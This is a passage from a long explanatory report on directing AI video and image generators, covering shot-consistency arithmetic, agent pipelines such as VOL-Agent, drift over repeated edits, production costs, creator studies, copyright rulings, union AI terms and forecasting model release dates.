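A better model matters much less to someone who can already work shot by shot. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the number of generations needed from 10,240 to 93 with the first method, but only from 20 to 12.5 with the second.

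### Why consistency is harder

Real shots have to match, so they aren't independent. Suppose the prompt allows four clearly different versions of the main character, all equally likely, and the user takes the first acceptable shot as the standard. Each of the other nine shots must then be acceptable and show the same version, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. Those nine shots take eight attempts each on average, which brings the expected total to 2 + 9 × 8 = 74 attempts.

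If the user supplies a reference picture that produces the right version 90% of the time, the probability for each later shot rises to 0.45. The total then falls to 2 + 9 / 0.45 = 22, almost as low as if the shots were independent.

Shots stay more alike when they all use the same reference. If each shot copies the one before it and differs from it by an amount s in a random direction, the tenth shot differs from the first by about s√9, or 3s. If all ten copy one fixed picture with the same size of random error, any two differ by about s√2, or 1.4s. In the chain, errors that always go the same way, such as slightly stronger colours each time, add up to 9s by the tenth shot.

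A reference picture fixes only the details it shows. It may show a woman's face and coat, but not which hand holds the cup or how far she has crossed the room. A replacement for one shot in a finished ten-shot film has to match the other nine on such details. If a new shot is usable on its own half the time, and independently matches each of the others 90% of the time, it succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.9⁹, or 19%. The replacement then takes about five attempts on average, instead of the two it would take if it didn't have to match the other shots.

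MSBench shows what can happen when shots aren't matched. VideoGen-of-Thought, a research system that generates its shots independently, ranked second of the 14 systems for the look of its frames. But it scored 47 for keeping characters and objects the same across shots, while every other system scored at least 82. It scored 42 for keeping backgrounds the same, while the others scored at least 73.

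Consistency scores need careful reading because a video with only one shot can't be inconsistent between shots. Hailuo 2.3 scored 92.5 for characters and objects, but only 17% of its videos had two shots to compare. Huang and colleagues therefore report the two figures separately. Their automatic scores for characters and objects correlated only moderately (0.46) with people's ratings of individual videos.

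*Complementary Retrieval-Augmented Prompting for Consistent Long-Form Video Generation* (2026) uses a network that converts pictures into lists of numbers, so that similar pictures get similar lists. It compares the list for each appearance of a character with the average list for all of that character's appearances, instead of asking a model for a rating.

Generators still have difficulty keeping a face the same across shots. Without reference pictures, Seedance 2.0 scored 78 on this, and the other newer general-purpose models scored between 58 and 65. Reference pictures reduce the problem but don't remove it. *Bridging Your Imagination with Audio-Video Generation via a Unified Director* (2025) used Veo 3 to animate images and warned that faces and voices could still vary in long videos with several camera positions.

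### Agents that direct

Someone has to choose the references, write the shot list, check every result and decide what to redo. In an agent, a language model does this work. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026), a survey, divides planning into three levels: the script, the shot list, and the camera and staging of each shot. MAViS, one of the systems it covers, also plans the characters, keyframes and audio.

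*VOL-Agent* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that treats a film a bit like a computer program. GPT-6.1 Sol turns a script into code that lists the characters, places and shots and records which shots depend on which. Before any costly video generation, a checker confirms that every name refers to something and that no shots depend on each other in a circle. The language model then writes detailed instructions for each shot and chooses the tools. GPT-Image-2 makes reference pictures and MiniMax H3 makes the video.

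After each shot, Gemini 3.7 Flash examines the clip and records where everyone ended up. If the plan has a character entering a room but the clip ends at the doorway, the next prompt can start from the doorway. A critic scores the clip and identifies its faults, the agent rewrites the prompt, and H3 generates the shot again. The language model can also build the scene in the 3D program Blender and give H3 a clay render to follow.

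Yang and colleagues tested this on 20 film scripts. VOL-Agent's films averaged about 22 shots and four minutes each. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored the results from 0 to 5 on seven qualities, including consistency, staging and how well the story held together:

| Method | Video model | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| VOL-Agent with Blender | MiniMax H3 | 4.15 |
| VOL-Agent | MiniMax H3 | 3.75 |
| Continuing from the previous shot | Seedance 2.0 Fast | 3.71 |
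| CineCrew | MiniMax H3 | 3.48 |
| Continuing from the previous shot | MiniMax H3 | 3.28 |
| MovieAgent | MiniMax H3 | 3.19 |
| ViMax | MiniMax H3 | 3.15 |
| ScriptAgent | MiniMax H3 | 2.64 |

In the two rows without a named agent, a language model still planned the shots and an image model made references, but each shot continued from the last. Three of the seven rival agents scored lower than this with the same video model, and two more beat it by less than 0.02, so elaborate planning doesn't always produce a better film. Replacing H3 with Seedance added 0.43 points, nearly as much as the 0.47 that VOL-Agent added without Blender. The release of a better video model can therefore offset much of an agent's advantage.

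The rival systems often made basic mistakes. In MovieAgent's video, a rider's helmet disappeared during the ride. Agents with long-term memory reused the same scene in different shots, so the rider never seemed to get anywhere. VOL-Agent's lowest score, even with Blender, was 3.76 for transitions between shots. In a separate comparison, recording the end of each shot raised the transition score from 3.25 to 3.67.

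VOL-Agent's lead may be somewhat inflated, because its critic and the final judge are both Gemini models and may share biases. But five evaluators with backgrounds in film production also preferred it to CineCrew, MovieAgent and Co-Director, which makes the lead more credible.

Yang and colleagues also compared redrawing with revising. On a subset of the scripts, the average score was 3.98 with one attempt per shot, 4.01 with the best of six attempts, and 4.16 with one attempt followed by one revision. If the attempts differed a lot and the critic could recognise the best, six should have helped much more. The critic may have chosen badly, or the attempts may have shared faults because they shared a prompt. A shot that succeeds 5% of the time because of a bad prompt takes 20 attempts on average, so fixing the prompt is usually less work.

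The subset was probably tiny, since the single-attempt scores look like averages over 14 shots and the 13 transitions between them. But removing the critic in the full test also lowered the score, from 4.15 to 3.96. Further revisions added little, with scores of 4.20 after two and 4.21 after three.

Agents can also produce a previsualisation instead of final footage. This is the rough animated version of a film that a crew makes to plan its shots. *Mind-of-Director* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose agents write the script, build 3D scenes in a game engine, place the characters and plan the camera. The whole process takes about 25 minutes per idea, and the user can then adjust the scene, action and camera on one timeline.

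### Errors that build up

Removing the noise from a whole clip at once keeps it coherent but fixes its length. To make longer videos, a model generates them in chunks, using each chunk as context for the next. *BAgger* (Po, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains why quality then drifts. The model is trained with clean frames as context, but in use it has to continue from its own slightly faulty frames, and it builds on their faults.

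Developers have several ways to reduce drift. *Clean Forcing* (2026) explains that MAGI-1, an earlier model from Sand.ai, trains with noise added to the context so that it learns to cope with imperfect frames. Other methods retrain the full model on 10,000 to more than 100,000 clips. *Clean Forcing* reduces drift at least as well with no more than 340 clips, none of them real video.

Image editing has the same problem. *MTEdit* (2026) finds that most editors, including closed commercial ones, lose visual quality over eight successive edits. *Omni IIE Bench* (2026) finds that all the models it tested preserve the background much worse over several edits than over one.

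*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (2026) measures this strictly, over 100 sessions of ten edits. A session counts as a success at edit k only if each of the first k edits did what the user asked and left the rest of the picture unchanged. If each edit had an independent 90% chance of success, only 35% of sessions would succeed through all ten. The same calculation applies to the ten-shot film, but repairing an edited picture takes more work. Each picture contains the results of all earlier edits, so a user who notices at the tenth edit that the third went wrong may have to redo eight.

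Dorfman, Goren and colleagues (2026), in *ACEdit*, tested sequences of ten edits on 252 photographs and found a way to reduce the damage. They made an image editor, FLUX.2 Klein, practise on its own output for ten edits in a row. A second model supplied the corrections, working from the original photo and all the instructions so far, so errors in the intermediate pictures could not mislead it. A third model rated the final images from 1 to 5:

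| Version of the editor | Image quality | Other content preserved | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.73 | 3.03 | 3.31 |
| After the new training | 3.19 | 3.85 | 3.38 |
| Same training, with the original photo as an extra input | 3.46 | 4.08 | 2.80 |

The last row shows the limits of references. When the editor was also given the original photo, it preserved more but undid the user's earlier changes. In one sequence, a stool it had turned yellow at the third edit was blue again by the sixth. A reference that keeps a character's appearance constant can interfere when the user wants to change it.

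The new training took about 4.4 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip and used 96 synthetic images. Developers of media models may therefore be able to fix some faults quickly between major versions, without collecting votes from people.

The trained editor still made unrequested changes. When Dorfman and colleagues asked it to make a hiker smile, it also removed the sunglasses it had added earlier. They found that existing models can keep their quality over long sequences if each edit replaces the subject and the background, because the model then generates new content. Quality loss builds up mainly in the parts the user wants to keep, because the model copies them again at every edit.

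## What does step-by-step direction change in creative production?

Once a generator can take direction, making each picture or shot takes much less work, and people spend more of their time deciding what to make, choosing between versions and correcting mistakes. Filmmakers' accounts of short films fit this well. But most figures for the savings come from people who made the films or sell the tools, and there is little evidence on what has happened to film jobs. Direction also affects ownership, because US copyright depends on how much of the result a person controlled.

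### From script to final cut

*Even After (Prelude)* describes how Leckie made a short film of the same name. He painted many of the shots by hand on a computer and used AI to make the paintings look like photographs. He trained a LoRA, a small add-on that teaches an image model a particular look, on these pictures and generated further shots. He then animated each shot with AI video tools, edited the film and corrected its colours in ordinary software, and wrote, recorded and mixed the music.

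Compared with a conventional shoot, the work changes roughly like this:

| Stage | Shrinks | Remains | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Little | Writing | Testing scenes as rough clips |
| Design | Building sets, props and costumes | Deciding how everything looks | Preparing reference pictures, training an add-on |
| Shooting | Camera, lighting and location work | Acting, if the film depends on it | Generating and sorting many versions |
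| Editing | Reshoots | Choosing and ordering shots, colour | Checking for changed faces and invented details |
| Music | Little, in Leckie's case | Composing and recording | None, in Leckie's case |

An AI film can still involve acting when no actor appears on screen. *Next Floor*, by van gogh pretzel 1998, describes an AI remake of a short film by Denis Villeneuve. The maker of the remake recorded performances on video and transferred the expressions to the generated characters. The remake took almost 1,000 generated images and videos and about 120 hours of work over three weeks.

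*A director generated 3,229 AI shots to make one film* (Dean, 2026) reports that Kévin Mendiboure made *Catacombs* alone in 242 hours, from a ten-year-old idea that he had considered unmakeable. If the finished film had 150 shots, each made from one picture and one clip, he discarded about nine in ten of his 3,229 generations. Mendiboure thinks the script is the most important part of any film, with or without AI.

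Those 242 hours average 4.5 minutes per generation, including whatever time he spent on other tasks. If he needed two minutes to look at each result and decide what to do next, that would take 108 hours, and a faster generator wouldn't reduce it. He could save that time only if more attempts succeeded or if a program could choose for him. Programs aren't yet very good at choosing. When the VOL-Agent system used an AI critic to pick the best of six attempts at each shot, the film's score barely rose.

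The claim about scarce work holds up reasonably well for these films, although directors have always chosen between takes and editors have always discarded most of the footage. The bigger change is probably that one person can now make these choices for a whole film without first hiring people to build, light and shoot it.

### What the productions cost

Two of the most quoted examples come from Artlist, a music and stock-footage company. It made a short science-fiction series, *The Arc*, for about $38,000, according to gen-ai.news' *Can AI Make a Sci-Fi Series for $38,000?* (2026). Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026), an investment firm's market analysis, reports that Artlist also made a Super Bowl advertisement in five days for a few thousand dollars, while most advertisers spent $5 million to $15 million on production and talent.

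The advertisement's figure probably leaves out wages. Five people earning $500 a day would cost $12,500 over five days, which is more than a few thousand dollars. Mendiboure's 242 hours would cost $12,100 at $50 an hour, before he paid for any generation. The other advertisers' budgets also include celebrities' fees, which AI tools don't lower.

Artlist paid the same $8 million for airtime as other advertisers, so its total cost was about 38% to 65% lower than a typical advertiser's, even though it had almost eliminated production costs.

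Toolmakers often quote larger percentages. *This AI tech founder wants to kill the $200m Movie* (Dean, 2026) quotes Nikola Todorovic, co-founder of the company that created Autodesk's AI effects software Flow Studio, as saying that the software can cut production costs by 95%. The total saving depends heavily on which costs that percentage applies to. If effects and animation make up 30% of a film's budget, cutting their cost by 95% saves 28.5% of the total.

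The savings look most plausible for advertisements and corporate videos, because these are short and a company's own staff can fix mistakes before anyone else sees them. According to Activant Capital, Kling's advertisers make videos for over 60% less than with traditional production, the freelance marketplace Fiverr reportedly makes commercials for about a tenth of the usual cost, and Zoom cut its video production time by 90%. These figures also seem to come from the companies involved.

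Generating a 100-minute film can already cost 500 million won ($366,000), the head of Studio Meta-K, a Korean AI company, told an industry event in Taipei, as Фильм Про's *«Цифровая пленка» за миллионы* reports. He warned that AI companies are selling below cost to win customers. If prices rose tenfold, generation would cost $3.66 million, about as much as the entire production budget of an average Asian film.

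His figure also suggests how much material a feature film discards. Activant Capital cites an estimate that a ten-second Sora clip cost OpenAI about $1.30 in computing. A 100-minute film has 600 such clips, which would cost $780 if every first attempt worked. A bill of $366,000 is about 470 times as much, so the studio must be making many attempts, paying much more per clip, or both.

Large studios haven't found an easy way around these problems. Lionsgate licensed its film library to Runway in late 2024 to build a custom model, but within a year the project was reportedly failing. Activant Capital explains that one studio's library is far too small to train a versatile model, so the results tend to resemble the studio's existing films. Fine-tuning a general model can also go wrong, because the model may ignore the studio's footage or memorise it.

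AI filmmaking is still hard even for people who do it for a living, according to the filmmaker David Bianchi and the heads of Fairground and pocket.watch. They also think studios should not ignore it (Seitz, 2026, *AI Creators Want You to Know AI Filmmaking Is Still 'F--king Hard'*).

### What studies of creators have found

Researchers outside these companies mostly agree that much of the work is controlling and correcting the output. *Map2Video* (2025) surveyed 34 filmmakers, who used AI video tools at every stage from planning to post-production. They wanted to explore ideas, finish faster and visualise things too expensive or impossible to shoot. Their main difficulty was getting the video to match what they had in mind.

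*CraftTrace* interviewed six filmmakers about changes that affect several shots, such as replacing a character. They had to find the affected shots one by one, repeatedly write similar prompts, and check by eye that the results matched. The director of a conventional film would rarely consider replacing the lead actor after the shoot, so some of this is extra work that people do because such changes have become possible.

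Many professionals use generators for work the audience never sees. *PrevizWhiz* (2026) recruited ten people from film and animation, five of whom had tried video generation. The group often used generative tools for storyboards, pitches, posters and exploratory sequences. In *A Text-Native Interface for Generative Video Authoring* (2026), seven of ten participants already used generative AI when making videos, but only two used a video model every week, and both had jobs closely tied to AI video.

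*Hybrid Cinematography* (2026) studies a task that hardly existed before, in which a filmmaker records a take and later asks a model to add a camera move, such as an orbit around the performer. The model has to invent whatever the real camera didn't see. The researchers built a tool that reconstructs the scene in 3D and shows where the model is likely to invent footage, so the crew can plan for this while still on set. They tried it with seven experienced filmmakers.

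These samples are all too small to estimate how much time generators save. *Designing with Cinematic Language* (2026) interviewed ten people and *Rewriting Video* (2026) recruited 12. If five of ten people report a problem, the true share in the wider population could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. The participants may not be typical either. Those in *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State* were mostly in their early twenties, and 18 of them used generative AI almost daily.

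The larger studies concern images and writing. *Generative AI, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) analysed over 4 million artworks by more than 50,000 users of an art-sharing site. Artists who adopted image generators became 25% more productive, and viewers became 50% more likely to mark each of their works as a favourite. Zhou and Lee concluded that the necessary skills are probably having ideas and filtering the results, which is close to the claim about deciding and selecting. But the artists chose whether to use AI, so other differences between adopters and non-adopters could explain some of the gain.

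*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) avoided that problem with an experiment that randomly gave some of 293 writers access to story ideas from a language model. Writers who could request up to five ideas produced stories that readers rated about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than stories written without AI. The task was a very short story, so the result may not carry over to a film that takes months.

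### Jobs and commissions

The best evidence on commissions comes from freelance work. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) compared job posts on a large freelancing platform with posts for jobs that AI could not easily do. Relative to those jobs, posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared, and posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT's launch. The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid better. This fits the idea that routine production shrinks and judgment becomes more valuable, but that does little for people who depended on the routine work. The data predate most of the tools for directing a generator.

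The effect of AI is much harder to isolate in film and television. In the summary of its 2026 contract, the Writers Guild of America attributes the fall in writing jobs to a contraction of the industry and doesn't mention AI as a cause. Studios were cutting back for other reasons before video generators were good enough to use, so the fall in jobs is weak evidence that AI replaced anyone.

More productions could in theory make up for smaller crews. If an advertisement that needed 40 people now needs five, total employment stays the same only if companies make eight times as many advertisements. Some companies will make more, since cheaper production lets them make a different version for every city. But an eightfold rise seems unlikely, and even if it happened, the new jobs would not suit everyone who lost an old one.

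### Who is the author?

US copyright protects only what a human author has created. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025) applies this rule to AI and concludes that existing law can settle whether work made with AI is protected. Using AI as an assistant doesn't affect protection. Material isn't protected if AI made it entirely or if a person had too little control over it.

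The Office's position depends on what the person contributed:

| Human contribution | What copyright can cover |
|---|---|
| Prompts alone, even detailed ones | Nothing in the output |
| A drawing, photo or text that is still perceptible in the output | The person's own material |
| Choosing and arranging AI-generated material | The arrangement, if it is creative enough |
| Changing AI-generated material | The changes, if they are original enough |

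The Copyright Office considers prompts to be instructions that convey ideas, which copyright has never protected. Its reasoning, as summarised in Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says*, is that users don't control how their words become a picture. A generator may add things they didn't ask for or leave out things they did, and the same prompt can give different results each time.

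US courts have ruled out copyright in the simplest case, where a machine is named as the only author. Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture and listed his computer system as its sole author. The US Copyright Office refused, and two courts upheld the refusal, as Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler's Bid* recounts. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal on 2 March 2026, according to *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright* (Mills, 2026). But Thaler claimed no human contribution, so the rulings give little guidance on works made by people who direct a generator.

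*Allen v. Perlmutter* is the more important case. Jason Allen used over 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, and it won first prize in a competition at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains his argument that Midjourney is a creative tool like a camera. The Supreme Court accepted photographs as works of authorship in 1884, even though the camera produces much of the image. Allen also complains that the Copyright Office demands more precise control from him than it has ever demanded of other artists, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art*.

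The government answers that Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney made the expressive choices. The U.S. Copyright Office's *US Reply Brief and Cross Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes his later changes in Photoshop as modest. Allen could have registered those changes by disclaiming the AI-generated parts, but he refused. Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026) lists the case as still undecided in July 2026.

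The camera comparison is good but not decisive, because a photographer who moves a lamp can predict fairly well how the shadows will change, while someone who rewrites a prompt often can't predict the result. The number of prompts doesn't establish control either, since 600 attempts may only show persistence.

Step-by-step direction should improve a user's claim for the same reason. According to Sidley's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Report on Artificial Intelligence and Copyrightability*, the Office believes users of tools that let them select and place individual elements should be able to get copyright if the result is original enough. Choosing and arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough. On 30 January 2025, the day after publishing the report, the Office registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey, head of the software company Invoke, had built the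 image from about 35 AI edits to selected areas and gave the Office a time-lapse video of the process. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the elements.

A record like Keirsey's helps to prove authorship but doesn't create it. A filmmaker might keep reference drawings, rejected versions, dated project files and notes on why one version was better. By the Office's reasoning, a grey 3D animation built to guide a shot probably helps more than a written shot list, because it is the filmmaker's own work and its movements may be visible in the final video. Reference images don't guarantee success. Ankit Sahni supplied his own photograph for the AI-assisted picture *Suryast*, and after the Office refused to register the picture, he sued on administrative law grounds.

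Even a successful copyright claim may cover only part of a film. In *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book with AI-generated pictures, the Copyright Office protected the text and the arrangement but not the individual images. Copying a whole AI film would probably infringe the copyright in its script and editing, but copying a single unaltered AI-generated shot might not. Reed Smith points out that the Office left room for a different conclusion if later tools give users enough control.

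### The actors' and writers' agreements

Union contracts limit how studios can use AI, even where copyright law allows the use. Members of SAG-AFTRA, the American screen actors' union, ratified a new film and television agreement on 4 June 2026 with 91.42% of votes in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) puts turnout at about 19%, so about one in six eligible members voted for the agreement.

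The agreement distinguishes between two kinds of artificial performer. A digital replica reproduces a real actor's voice or appearance. A synthetic is an AI-generated character that looks like a real person but isn't recognisable as anyone in particular. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the main changes for replicas:

- A replica gets the same protection if the producer makes it from ordinary footage instead of a scan.
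- Producers can alter a performance without new consent only within the script the actor had received by the last day of filming the scene.
- A producer who uses a replica made by someone else must pay at least the daily minimum, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live actor would earn them.
- Dubbing an actor into another language with a replica will need consent on productions that start filming from 1 July 2027.
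- Producers can't use a replica during a strike if the use needs consent and the actor could refuse to work.

The second rule matters for multi-step direction because, without it, a director who can edit a performance by typing an instruction might rewrite a scene months after the actor has finished working on it.

Producers agreed not to replace a human with a synthetic in a human role unless the synthetic brings "significant additional value". They have to notify the union and bargain first, and show that a replica of a real actor wouldn't do. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that the contract doesn't define the phrase "significant additional value". The studios had rejected the simpler "Tilly Tax", named after the AI actress Tilly Norwood, which would have made them pay into a fund whenever they used a synthetic.

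Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects bargaining and arbitration to take about a month and thinks the uncertainty will deter producers. That seems plausible while synthetic performers are rare. But if one large studio won an early arbitration, the vague wording could start to disadvantage the actors.

SAG-AFTRA's 2025 contract for advertisements requires 48 hours' notice before an actor works on creating or using a replica, according to DLA Piper (2025).

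The Writers Guild of America's rules deal more directly with the shift from making work to correcting it. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay to rewrite must treat that person as the first writer and can't pay only the rewrite fee. Studios must also disclose any AI-generated material they give writers, and they can't require writers to use AI, though a writer may choose to with the company's consent. The writers won these terms in 2023 and kept them in a contract that runs until 1 May 2030.

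Without the rewrite rule, a studio could have used AI to turn a well-paid job into a lower-paid one, even if the writer had to do just as much thinking. These two contracts don't cover designers, effects artists and freelancers, who can face the same problem, or someone like Mendiboure, who worked alone.

Both unions also won the right to be notified if a studio licenses their members' work to train a commercial generator. They can then ask to discuss payment, but the contracts don't guarantee any.

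### When the model changes during a project

A feature film can take a year or two to make, while main versions of a video model typically arrive every five to ten months. A film's makers are therefore likely to see their model replaced at least once before they finish. Other companies will also overtake their tool. Activant Capital quotes an estimate that the top five video models had a half-life of about 30 days in mid-2025. At that rate, only one in eight would still be in the top five after three months.

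Creative teams can tolerate a newer model overtaking the one they use, but losing access to their model is worse. The public had Sora 2 for 208 days and developers had it for 353. If 90-day projects had started evenly over those periods, the closure would have interrupted 43% of the public's projects and 25% of the developers'. OpenAI gave app users 33 days' notice and developers six months, so developers who had started a 90-day project before the notice had time to finish it. According to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, Disney had intended to use Sora for planning shots, marketing and special effects, and had to give up those plans.

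A replacement model may be better but still produce shots that don't match the filmmaker's existing ones. The previous example of a ten-shot film assumed that a usable new shot matches each of the other nine 90% of the time, so replacing one shot takes about five attempts. If a new model has a slightly different look and the chance of each match falls to 70%, the chance that an attempt succeeds drops from 19% to 2%, and the replacement takes about 50 attempts.

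Saving the prompt doesn't solve this, because each run starts from new noise. Many tools let users save a seed, a number that reproduces the starting noise. But the seed recreates the old clip only with the same model, settings and software, so the result can change if the developer updates any of them.

Skills are partly tied to a model too. Activant Capital gave six video models the same prompt and reported clear differences, with Kling suited to structured, frame-by-frame control and Veo to photorealism. A technique can become less reliable even within one family, as dissolves did between Kling 2.6 and 3.0. Unlike knowing how to stage a scene, knowing which words produce a dissolve in one version doesn't carry over to other versions or tools.

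Filmmakers can protect a project in several ways, each with a cost:

| Defence | What it protects against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use a fixed version | Unannounced changes | The developer can still withdraw it, and the project misses improvements |
| Use a model with open weights | Changes and withdrawal | The user has to run it or pay a host, and the best closed models may be stronger |
| Save reference pictures, sounds and 3D scenes | Having to design everything again | Time to prepare them, and another model will interpret them differently |
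| Finish and export each scene before starting the next | Losing completed work | Later changes to the story become expensive |

Leckie's method combines two of these. His LoRA works only with the image model he trained it for, or a close relative, so he needs to keep copies of both the LoRA and the model. His paintings will work as references for almost any future model, so it makes sense to put more effort into them than into the LoRA. It also makes sense to start a scene with a model only if the whole scene can be finished before the model is likely to disappear.

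### Wider access and its costs

The strongest argument for these tools is that they let people make things nobody would have funded. No studio had to approve *Catacombs*, for example. A filmmaker can also try a scene in three styles and discard two, whereas a conventional production would have to choose one before building the set. There is demand for this, even if enthusiasts understate the work involved.

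More people making films doesn't necessarily mean more variety. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, stories written with AI ideas were rated more highly but were more similar to one another. Zhou and Lee found that AI users' most original images became more novel in subject over time, while their average image became less so. Visual style became less novel both at its most original and on average. People who accept the first attractive result will probably add to this sameness, though those who start from hand-painted references, as Leckie did to keep a personal voice, may largely avoid it.

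The people whose work went into the training data often had no say. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. are suing Midjourney, and a judge has ordered the studios to hand over some information about their own use of AI, as Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports. In another lawsuit, the car photography company Evox accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its pictures without permission, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. In December 2025, YouTube creators brought similar cases against ByteDance and Meta over videos.

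Developers can train on licensed material instead, but so far this has limited their models' quality or reach. Adobe built its Firefly models on licensed data and promises to cover commercial users' legal costs, but some users complain of generic and distorted results. Moonvalley trained a video model only on licensed footage, using about a fifth as much data as its competitors had available. In June 2026 it joined forces with the AI company Reka and moved its researchers towards robotics and simulation. Activant Capital takes this as a sign that it is hard to build a business on licensed data alone. If courts made unlicensed training expensive, Moonvalley's approach would become much more attractive, though filmmakers would probably pay more for every attempt.

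## How is a release record turned into a forecast?

People use release records to forecast three things: the date of the next version, how much better it will be, and when a model will be able to do a particular task. Past intervals narrow the release date to a range of about a month, but only while the developer keeps to its release habits. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because METR's published doubling times imply that time horizons grow between 3.6-fold and 17-fold in a year. Developers also have new capabilities in-house a few weeks to about half a year before they release them publicly.

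An answer to one of these questions may not help answer another. For example, GPT-5.1 arrived 98 days after GPT-5 but scored slightly lower on the ECI. Someone waiting for a model that can handle week-long tasks may get one from a different company.

### The date of the next Claude Opus

The simplest way to forecast a release is to assume that the next interval will resemble past intervals. The five intervals from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 were 73, 70, 42, 57 and 60 days, so the median is 60. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is dated 22 September, so the median forecast for the next Opus is 60 days later, on 21 November.

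A range follows from ranking the intervals by length. Suppose they are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. The next interval is then as likely as any of the earlier ones to be the longest of the whole set, and after n intervals

chance that the next one is longer than all of them = 1 / (n + 1)

After five intervals, the next one has a 1/6 chance (17%) of being the longest so far and the same chance of being the shortest. That leaves a 2/3 chance that it will last between 42 and 73 days, which would put the release between 3 November and 4 December. This calculation doesn't require a bell curve or any other assumption about how the lengths vary, but a confident range requires a lot of data. A forecaster needs 19 intervals, or more than three years of releases at the Opus pace, for a 90% chance that the next interval falls between the shortest and the longest so far.

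Each day without a release rules out some of the shorter intervals, so the chance of a record wait rises:

| Days without a new Opus | Date | Chance that the wait exceeds 73 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 September | 1/6 |
| 42 | 3 November | 1/5 |
| 57 | 18 November | 1/4 |
| 60 | 21 November | 1/3 |
| 70 | 1 December | 1/2 |

Opus 5.5 appears to have still been the newest Opus on 5 December, 74 days after its launch, so the one-in-six outcome happened. That alone is weak evidence that Anthropic has slowed down, because a forecaster using this method on many model families should see such an outcome about one time in six.

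The remaining wait is harder to estimate because none of the five intervals lasted this long. If Opus intervals roughly follow a bell curve centred on 60 days, with the spread seen so far, there is an even chance of a new Opus by about 13 December. If instead a release is equally likely on any day, the time already spent waiting makes no difference. Five releases in 376 days then give an average interval of 75 days, and the even-chance date is 26 January 2027, six weeks later than under the first assumption.

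Older releases can help a little. The two intervals before Opus 4.5 were 75 and 111 days. With those added, the current interval can still take three of the eight possible ranks, and in two of those three it ends by day 111. This gives roughly a two in three chance of a new Opus by 11 January. The estimate also assumes that Anthropic's pace hasn't changed since mid-2025, which is doubtful.

### When a developer's plans change

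The intervals between releases stop being exchangeable when a developer moves staff and chips to another model tier, as Anthropic seems to have done in 2026. In *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5, its fourth model in two months*, Constantin (2026) counted several launches in a period when Opus users got only one new version. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, 12 days after Opus 4.8. On 9 November, six days into the forecast window for the next Opus, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 instead.

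Opus and Fable are close substitutes. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Opus 5 as close to Fable 5 in intelligence at half the price. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matched Fable 5.1 on most work, and *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) notes that it undercut a flagship released only a few weeks earlier. Each new Opus therefore takes customers from the current Fable, so Anthropic has a reason to time the release of one around the other.

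Forecasting Anthropic's next large model of either tier avoids the problem of switching between tiers, but the pooled series is more erratic, and the forecast is no use to someone who needs an Opus-priced model. From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5, the intervals between releases in either tier were 12, 45, 39 and 21 days. Their median was 30 days, so the forecast from 22 September would have been 22 October. Fable 5.2 arrived 18 days after that date.

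A late release should also make a forecaster less confident in the record itself. Suppose that in September she gave a 10% chance that Anthropic would skip an Opus release in favour of another tier. If it did skip one, a wait of more than 73 days was certain, and if it didn't, the chance of such a wait was 1/6. After 73 days with no new Opus, the chance that Anthropic has changed its plans is

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 1/6) = 0.40

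So her doubt has quadrupled. The 10% is a guess that can't be calculated from past intervals. Sora is the extreme case: two intervals of almost equal length gave a precise date for a third version, which OpenAI never released.

Other information can matter more than the intervals between past releases. Anthropic has a stock of unreleased models, which makes an early release more likely than it would seem based on its release record alone. But its postponed pretraining run should mainly affect later versions.

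### What prediction markets add

Prediction markets are one way to bring in such information. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks a release has a 60% chance will buy at 40 cents and sell at 80, so the price tends towards the traders' combined estimate of its probability.

A market on a release date typically has one contract for each deadline. If "by 31 December" costs 40 cents and "by 31 January" costs 75, traders put the chance of a January release at about 35%, and the median date falls in January. A series of such contracts gives a full range of dates, much as the ranked intervals do.

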